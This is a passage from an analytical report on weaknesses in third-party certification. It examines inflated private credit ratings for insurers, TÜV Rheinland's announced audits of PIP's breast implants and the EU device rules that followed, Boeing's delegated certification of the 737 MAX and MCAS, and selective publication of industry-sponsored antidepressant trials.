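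Several comparisons suggest that the private ratings are too high. Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter and found that the privately rated ones carried a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower, after controlling for features such as maturity and collateral. A bond's charge also fell when it switched from a public to a private rating. Correcting for this inflation removes roughly half of the improvement in portfolio risk that the 2021 reform appeared to achieve.

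Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, a difference equivalent to two to three rating notches. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026), this means a private BBB is about as risky as a public BB+ or BB, which are both below investment grade.

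Drexler and Polacek find less rating inflation, one notch across all grades, though they also find three notches among investment-grade bonds. They caution against inferring inflation from yields alone. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable public ones, but a substantial part of that compensates investors for the difficulty of selling the bonds, which ratings are not meant to measure.

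The agencies dispute these findings. Morningstar called the Columbia paper "severely flawed" and complained that it treats all the agencies as one. The data indeed do not show which agency rated the assets that lost money. KBRA's rebuttal, *Private Credit*, is subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing". They have a point about the scale of the problem. Loss rates were below 1%, and the Columbia researchers estimate that accurate ratings would require about $4.5 billion more capital, less than 1% of the assets concerned. However, these were fairly good years for borrowers, and the AAA mortgage securities also had low losses until 2007.

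Private ratings also suggest that having investors pay is not enough to prevent inflated ratings. Investors often pay for these ratings, yet Drexler and Polacek still find them inflated, because an insurer that wants to hold less capital benefits from a high rating just as an issuer does. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) similarly found that ratings were biased towards the positions that paying clients already held, though less so where a company's investors were sophisticated enough to notice. S&P probably gave stricter ratings in 1973 because most of its subscribers wanted to know which bonds were safe.

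The NAIC had its own evidence before most of these studies appeared. Its staff examined 109 securities that they had graded and that later received a private rating. The private ratings were on average three notches higher. These cases were probably not typical, since an insurer has most reason to seek a second grade when it dislikes the first, but they show how much an insurer could gain by seeking one. The NAIC published the review in June 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025 after industry objections, saying that the review needed "further editorial work". By June 2026 it had not published a new version.

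The NAIC has nevertheless tightened the rules. Since 2022 insurers have had to give it the agency's written reasons for each private rating, and since 2024 a security without them can count as CCC-rated, with a capital charge of 23.8%. In January 2026 regulators gained the power to contest a rating they consider unreasonable. They can compare it with the security's yield, other agencies' ratings of similar securities and their own staff's assessment.

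The NAIC is also working on a form of back-check, an independent repeat of an auditor's measurement used to grade the auditor. It would test whether agencies' ratings are appropriate, and could bar the ratings of an agency with persistent problems from use in the capital rules. An agency would then have something to lose by being lenient, even when its clients are happy. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the NAIC was also looking into the ratings on data-centre debt, which has almost no history of defaults from which to judge them.

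## Breast implants and the CE mark in Europe

In the European Union (EU), private firms called notified bodies decide whether to certify a high-risk medical device, as Cohen (2012) explains in *Notified bodies*. Their certificates determine whether the device can be sold at all, while a credit rating affects who may hold a bond. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether such a device can go on sale.

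A notified body is usually a private firm. A member state designates it to examine certain products and notifies the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which can be in another country. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, from class I (low) through IIa and IIb to class III (high). Breast implants have been in class III since September 2003. Under the directive that then applied, before certifying a class III device, a notified body usually visited the factory to audit the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its written procedures for controlling design, production and final inspection. It also examined a dossier describing the product's design, manufacture and performance. After certification, it periodically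 inspected the manufacturer to check that the company was still following its procedures.

The certificate therefore covered the implant's design on paper and the system for making it. No rule required the notified body to open a finished implant and analyse its contents.

### What TÜV Rheinland examined at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had cleared for use in the body. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

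The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, usually called *Schmitt*, records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

PIP used the warnings to prepare for the audits. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence of the unapproved gel before the auditors came. The auditors then saw a factory that appeared to follow its approved procedures.

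The fraud came to light because doctors noticed abnormally high rupture rates in the implants, as DW reported in *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). The French medical regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found that PIP was using a different silicone from the one in its approved file. More than a decade of audits had not uncovered the substitution.

A check of purchases might have exposed PIP much earlier. A factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, must buy 30 tonnes of the approved gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes, the other 20 came from somewhere else. The manufacturer could forge invoices, but an auditor can ask the supplier to confirm them. The manufacturer could also buy all 30 tonnes and throw most of it away, but then it would save nothing by cheating.

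### When a notified body has to look

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling a product, not to protect patients. It reasoned that letting patients rely on a contract between TÜV Rheinland and PIP would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely. It also found that regular announced visits were enough if nothing suggested improper production.

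Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court whether a notified body had to inspect devices and business records or make unannounced visits. It also asked whether a notified body acted to protect patients, so that they could claim damages from it directly.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. The directive said that a notified body "may" pay unannounced visits, and it left a good deal to the auditor's judgment. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain in force.

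The court also found that the procedure existed to protect the people who end up with the devices, contrary to what the German appeal court had said, but that this did not mean EU law gave them a right to damages. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but gave no further detail, and the court would not infer a right to compensation from that requirement alone. National law would decide when a negligent certifier had to pay, provided that it treated such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and did not make them practically impossible to win.

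The duty to act on evidence is weak because an auditor that never opens the invoices is unlikely to find evidence in them, and under *Schmitt* it had no general obligation to open them. A notified body that wanted to keep a client therefore had a legal reason, as well as a financial one, to avoid looking closely. The reports of ruptures in PIP's implants might have counted as a warning, but only if TÜV Rheinland received them or should have received them.

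The ruling also mattered outside medicine, because the EU uses notified bodies for many other products. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* discusses its consequences for private certification in EU law generally.

### Different answers in France and Germany

PIP went bankrupt and could not pay damages, so women in France also sought them from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million. An appeal court overturned the order in 2015, so around 1,700 women had to return the money. In 2018 France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the appeal ruling and ordered a retrial, according to Courthouse News.

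At the retrial in May 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in awarding the certificates, as Euronews reported in *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021). The case involved 2,700 women. According to The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants*, their lawyer said the ruling "definitively puts an end to the doubts" about the company's responsibility, but the court had yet to set the amount of damages.

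Other French cases proceeded at the same time as this one. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants from 14 countries, as Medical Brief reported in *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. In February 2023 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each. The average was €16,555, which the women's lawyers expected to be a benchmark for other victims, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

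If 20,000 women each received that average, the total would be about €330 million. This is only an illustration, since injuries differ and courts may not follow the benchmark, but it shows how far liability can exceed what an auditor earns from one client. However, the awards came 13 years after the fraud was discovered, and a manager deciding in 2000 how hard to examine PIP could reasonably have expected to retire before then.

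German courts have been much more reluctant. In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's own claim because it saw no sign that should have led TÜV Rheinland to do more. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that the device rules protect patients and that a notified body can owe damages for breaking them, and it sent the case back to a lower court. A German claimant can therefore sue a certifier in principle, but still has to prove that the certifier broke a specific duty.

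French and German courts applied the same directive to the same company's audits and disagreed about whether the audits had been good enough. The expected cost of a superficial audit to a notified body therefore depends partly on where injured patients sue.

### Was the auditor a victim too?

TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. This is at least partly true. A French criminal court convicted Mas of fraud, and the company had gone to some trouble to mislead its auditors. A quality-system audit also depends heavily on documents the manufacturer supplies. If every auditor had to assume its client might be a criminal, audits would take longer and cost more, and most of the extra money would be spent checking honest manufacturers.

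The defence is less convincing as an explanation of why the deception lasted so long. PIP could hide the gel because it knew when the auditors were coming. TÜV Rheinland had the legal power to arrive unannounced, ask for tests and demand any information it could justify needing, and the manufacturer had to allow all necessary inspections. TÜV Rheinland could have done all this without being a police force, but it would have taken time and might have annoyed a client that was free to hire another notified body.

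Hospitals may still have learned something from the certificate, since a manufacturer too disorganised to keep proper records would probably have failed the audit. But it gave them very little information about whether a manufacturer was lying about its materials, which was the risk that mattered for PIP's customers.

### A fake hip and 14 notified bodies

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* newspaper tested notified bodies directly. Their test bears on whether PIP was an unusual client or a sign of weak certification. They invented a metal-on-metal artificial hip called the Changi TMH, modelled on a real device that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Posing as its makers, they took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations.

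The investigation concluded that some of the notified bodies were more interested in attracting business than in protecting patients, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). This is useful evidence of how notified bodies treated a prospective customer, but weaker evidence of how many would have certified the hip, because a notified body can offer a quotation and later refuse a certificate.

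Still, a manufacturer needs only one certificate. If each of the 14 notified bodies independently had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a product, the figure used earlier to illustrate auditor shopping, a company that tried them all would get a certificate about 96% of the time. Strict bodies could do little about a lenient one in another country, because its certificate was valid across the EU.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

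In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which replaced the directive in May 2021. Several of its rules look like a response to PIP.

A notified body must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples from the finished devices or the production line during the visit. For class III devices, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of material the manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices. The quantity check is essentially the invoice check that Schmitt said would have caught PIP. A ten-year fraud would face at least two surprise visits, but a manufacturer might still escape detection for almost five years.

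The MDR also makes it harder to become a notified body. Under the directive, each state mostly judged its own applicants. Now experts from the Commission and other member states assess applicants alongside the national authority, so a lenient country has less freedom to designate lenient firms.

Another change addresses the practice of shopping for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and any application it withdrew before a decision. The second notified body can then ask what worried the first. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body that audits it.

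### The shortage of certifiers

The new requirements also applied to devices already on the market, so manufacturers needed fresh certificates for products they had sold for years. There were too few notified bodies to do the work in time, and many manufacturers were unprepared, so there was a risk that critical devices would disappear from the market (European Commission, 2025).

*Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, describes shortages and withdrawals of critical devices after the new rules began to apply. The EU responded by extending the transition several times, and it now ends in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on a device's risk class. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under old certificates until more than seven years after the Medical Device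 Regulation (MDR) took effect.

This is a safety problem, because a patient who cannot get a suitable device may be worse off than one who gets a device with an outdated certificate. It also weakens an auditor's threat to refuse certification. If a refusal or a long queue would leave hospitals without a product, governments will be under pressure to allow its sale anyway, and in this case they gave manufacturers more time.

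Part of the problem may have been temporary. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that notified bodies had hired and trained more staff to deal with the bottleneck. But according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), a Commission evaluation still found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays.

### The revision under way in late 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR. Certificates now last at most five years. Under the proposal they would generally have no expiry date, although notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews, according to a UK government memorandum. The proposal would also let remote audits replace some factory visits.

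The proposal is less clear about how often auditors would visit. The law firm Arthur Cox reads it as requiring a surveillance audit only once every two years. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reads it as allowing longer intervals in justified cases, but finds no fixed new interval in the core articles. The Commission would later set the details of unannounced visits and sample tests, based on the type of device and its risk.

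Notified bodies objected strongly in an open letter in July 2026, warning that the changes would largely abolish unannounced production checks. Joachim Bühler, who heads the German association of TÜV companies, said that many defects would come to light only after somebody became suspicious or patients had been hurt, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. *Schmitt* described a similar situation under the old directive, and PIP's fraud was discovered in this way.

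The objection is also self-interested, since notified bodies sell audits. The same statement warns that the changes put their finances at risk. The Council of the EU reports that several governments share that concern about the proposed fee reductions for very small manufacturers and question whether the Commission should be able to set notified bodies' fees at all. An auditor with weaker finances might find it harder to turn a client away.

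In *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, suggests a compromise that would base the frequency of audits, unannounced visits and document checks on risk. RAPS reported that Team-NB's representative Françoise Schlemmer has proposed fewer and shorter audits for manufacturers that pass several in a row. This would reward good manufacturers and free auditors for riskier ones. But PIP kept its certificate through eight announced visits, so a clean record should count for little unless some of the audits could have caught a cheating manufacturer.

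The proposal would also tighten supervision of the notified bodies. Joint teams of national and EU experts would help monitor them. Governments generally welcome this, though several worry about the cost. Another part would limit how far the EU's AI law applies to medical devices.

None of this is law yet. By June 2026 national governments broadly supported the aims but had not agreed on a common position, and several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. The Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The MDR's requirement for unannounced visits stays in force until the Parliament and the national governments agree on a final version.

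## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

TÜV Rheinland was at least a separate company from PIP, but many of the people who decide whether a new Boeing aircraft meets American safety rules work for Boeing.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves an airliner's design with a type certificate and each aircraft built to that design with an airworthiness certificate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer writes certification plans for showing that each part of the design meets the rules, then produces the tests and analyses. The FAA can decide for itself whether these are good enough, or delegate the decision to the manufacturer under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. When it delegates to Boeing, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives decide on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed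 to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays their salaries.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It certified the plane in March 2017. Two of the jets later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Much of what is publicly known about the certification comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

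### A new aircraft on an old certificate

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the FAA could amend the existing type certificate. For an amendment, the manufacturer mainly has to show that the changed parts meet current rules, and much of the rest can stay under older ones.

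The manufacturer can also ask for exceptions. Boeing got one that let it leave out a system that ranks warnings and displays them to the crew, which has been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982. The FAA accepted that installing it on the 737 would be impractical and expensive. In doing so, the FAA agreed to narrow the scope of the certification, which may have mattered because the pilots in both crashes faced a confusing mix of alerts.

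An amended design also appealed to airlines, whose pilots could move from the older 737 with little training. One of Boeing's design objectives was that these pilots would not need simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million in discounts to this one customer, and nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised all its options.

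The training goal affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based speed indicator, like the one on Boeing's 787, that pilots could compare with the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

### MCAS, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The 737 MAX's larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but certification rules require a smooth response. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

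The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed with a high angle of attack and a high g-force, a combination airline passengers would rarely experience.

In 2012 Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. One test pilot recovered in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a rating the FAA reserves for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should use that rating, since not all pilots would react quickly enough. Boeing chose the lower rating of "hazardous", assuming that trained pilots would typically respond in about four seconds.

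Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS mattered because, under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Each 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, and the rating did not require a second.

The safety of MCAS depended heavily on how quickly pilots reacted. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in a million, and the fleet makes five million flights a year. MCAS would activate by mistake about five times a year. If every crew reacted in time, nobody would die, but if one crew in five were too slow, there would be an average of one crash a year. If MCAS required a high reading from both sensors, and they failed independently, it would activate by mistake on about one flight in a trillion.

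In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing's programme leaders approved a new version of MCAS. It could act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. Slow flight doesn't produce high g-forces, so the new version could not require them as a second signal, and a false reading from one sensor could now activate it.

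Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses after this change. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

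The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On the following flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response from the pilot. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times.

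### What Boeing told the FAA

In mid-2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusts the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

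The description was technically correct, because MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System. Boeing also says its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, described it as new and disclosed its wider operating range. According to Boeing, FAA staff also saw the expanded version during flight tests.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, suggests how this could be true without the FAA understanding the system. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to disconnected groups. Some certification documents never mentioned MCAS's expansion to low speeds. The panel believed that if the FAA's engineers had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that examines an unusual design question. The certification produced 88 issue papers,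 none specifically about MCAS.

The FAA originally kept the authority to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the first to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version.

Pilots were told even less about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's leaders approved a more powerful version of the system, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing told the FAA that the system "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know that MCAS had been redesigned, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew.

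### Concealment, pressure or lack of expertise

There is good evidence of concealment. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing recorded in six internal documents that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could lose the aircraft. At least four authorised representatives had seen the documents, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

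But no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had presented MCAS and found gaps in the information, but its draft report identified no violation of the regulations. Much of the problem was therefore that Boeing could legally withhold important information.

The best evidence of pressure on delegated staff is a November 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower later gave to the committee. More than 520 members of Boeing's delegated unit took part. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Of those who had experienced pressure, 80% had done so more than once. When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure.

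These figures are worrying, especially since employees may understate such problems to their employer. But they don't show how often pressure changed a finding, and by pressure respondents could have meant anything from a tight deadline to a threat. The link to MCAS is also weaker than it first appears. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and the following June raised concerns about repeated activation. Colleagues wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty, and a review meeting concluded that no redesign was needed. The emails read more like engineers reassuring one another than managers silencing somebody. An authorised representative who shares the company's assumptions may miss a danger even without pressure.

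The third explanation is that the FAA lacked the expertise to check Boeing's work. The international panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and said they knew too little about MCAS. The FAA also assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise and respond to a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds, but the panel found no studies to support this. The US National Transportation Safety Board added that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure together with the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

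However, in some cases FAA engineers had the expertise and their managers overruled them. Eighteen FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected to how the MAX's rudder cable was protected against engine debris, but management sided with Boeing. In February 2019, FAA specialists rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and management reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. These cases look more like regulatory capture than a lack of expertise, and hiring more engineers would not by itself have fixed the problem.

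For MCAS, I think the combination of withheld information and too few FAA specialists mattered most, but the records don't show exactly how much each factor contributed. Engineers who knew about the ten-second result had no duty to report it, and FAA specialists had little reason to ask about a result they didn't know existed.

### The case for delegation

The people who design a new aircraft usually understand it best. Boeing engineers asked about the single sensor, slow pilot reactions and repeated activation years before the crashes. An FAA engineer reading a finished safety analysis might never have thought of these questions. AI companies that let outside evaluators work alongside their staff are trying to give the evaluators some of the knowledge that insiders have.

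The FAA also could not easily replace Boeing's staff. Certifying an airliner requires thousands of findings, most of them routine, and a government engineer who checks the strength of a seat bracket has less time for a new flight-control system. If the FAA had made every finding itself, it would have had to hire far more specialists or accept long delays, including delays to safety improvements.

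The United States also had an excellent airline safety record under delegation. That record makes a return to full government review harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer, since aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control improved too. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the international panel thought the FAA had delegated too much of the MAX's certification but recommended improving the system instead of overhauling it.

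The argument for delegation is strongest for routine findings and weakest for judgments like the MCAS hazard rating, where a stricter rating could have cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars. It also depends on the manufacturer's experts telling the regulator what they know.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the details and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.

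The law also requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf at a manufacturer and to give them access to FAA safety advisers. A supervisor who interferes with these individuals' work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. The law authorised money for more specialists, but it could not guarantee that managers would listen to them.

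One provision barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them but required the MAX fleet to get an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements across the fleet. As with European medical devices, the government relaxed a deadline that would have kept products off the market, but this time it got a safety improvement in exchange.

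### What the FAA took back and returned

The FAA took over the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, citing production problems. Boeing could no longer issue airworthiness certificates for these aircraft, but it kept its delegated role in approving designs.

Government inspection did not prevent the next serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it. The aircraft was about ten weeks old, so the FAA itself had issued its airworthiness certificate. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where a final inspection was unlikely to reveal that they were missing. The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 a month.

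From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks carrying out the final checks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. By then the FAA had also raised the production limit to 47 aircraft a month. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production, which makes sense after the Alaska Airlines accident.

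Alternating weeks with Boeing's inspectors gave the FAA something close to a back-check on their work, which it had not had for MCAS. However, Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results, so it had good reason to be careful. Similar findings could also mean that both sides were missing the same defects. A stronger test would have the FAA re-inspect a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had already passed, without telling Boeing in advance which ones.

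## Drug approval and trials run by the company that wants the approval

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can go on sale. A drug company cannot approve its own product the way Boeing's staff could approve many parts of the 737 MAX, and it cannot turn to another agency if it dislikes the FDA's decision. But the company designs and pays for the trials on which the FDA bases that decision, and usually runs them too.

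Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few people to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 trials, which often enrol hundreds or thousands of patients, test whether the drug works. For decades, the FDA usually wanted two successful Phase 3 trials. Phase 4 trials take place after approval.

In a typical phase 3 trial, doctors randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparator, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. They then compare the groups on the primary endpoint, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded. Success normally requires a statistically significant difference. By the usual standard, a drug with no effect would succeed by luck in about one trial in 40.

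### Choosing an easier question

The choice of comparator can greatly affect what a trial shows. Suppose 35 of every 100 patients recover on a placebo, 50 on the standard drug and 45 on a new one. A large trial against placebo will correctly show that the new drug works. But a doctor choosing between the two drugs needs to know that the old one is better, and a placebo trial cannot show this. Regulators still have reasons to accept placebo trials. These trials provide the clearest evidence of whether a drug works at all, and some patients can't take the standard treatment.

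A company can also gain by choosing its primary endpoint after seeing the data. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, there is a 22% chance that at least one will look like a success, and the company can report that one as primary. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the chance, but the company still gains from having a choice.

The company may also use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for benefit to the patient. Cholesterol, for example, can stand in for heart attacks. A trial can detect a change in cholesterol within weeks, but may need years and thousands of patients to detect a difference in deaths. Surrogates can bring good drugs to patients much sooner, but only if improving the surrogate also improves health.

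A drug can improve cholesterol without improving survival. Torcetrapib had a promising effect on cholesterol, but patients who took it with a statin died at a rate 58% higher than those who took the statin alone, according to figures in *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*. A trial that measured only cholesterol would have reported a true result and missed the deaths, which is the same scope narrowing as in the earlier test-design calculation.

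### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

A company must report all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials to the FDA to get a drug approved. For a long time, it had much more freedom over what it told doctors. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure how far the published record differed from the full one. They searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials in the FDA's reviews, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

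| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA had seen 38 in 74 (51%). The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. It is unclear from the study how much of this difference arose because companies never submitted their failed trials and how much because journals rejected them.

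The 11 negative trials published as positive are harder to attribute to journals' preference for positive results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which examined a larger set of depression trials, explains how negative trials came to be reported this way. The articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced a failed primary outcome with a successful secondary one, which readers could not have known without access to the FDA's reviews.

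In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that reporting had improved. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11%, and exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. However, they accurately reported all 15 positive trials, so a trial's result still affected what doctors read about it.

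Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, succeeded in two of its seven trials, and journals published both successes but none of the five failures. If the drug had no effect, two successes in two trials would happen by luck about once in 1,600 attempts, but at least two successes in seven trials would happen about once in 83. That is still fairly unlikely, and some of the failed trials tested doses outside the range the FDA later approved. So vilazodone may well work, but the evidence for it was much weaker than it looked to doctors who read the journals.

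In these cases, the regulator learned more from the audit than the public did. The FDA publishes many of its reviews, which made Turner and colleagues' work possible, but the public files have had gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the files the FDA provided on request for six antidepressants left out the average improvement in nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

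### Does the sponsor's money change the result?

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

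The review found no sign that companies get these results by running sloppier trials. On standard measures of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients properly, sponsored studies did about as well as others, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the usual checks were missing some other bias. Those checks mostly assess whether a trial answered its own question properly, so they can easily miss that the question was an easy one. The campaign group TranspariMED (2017) notes that the review lists the framing of questions among the ways sponsors can influence results.

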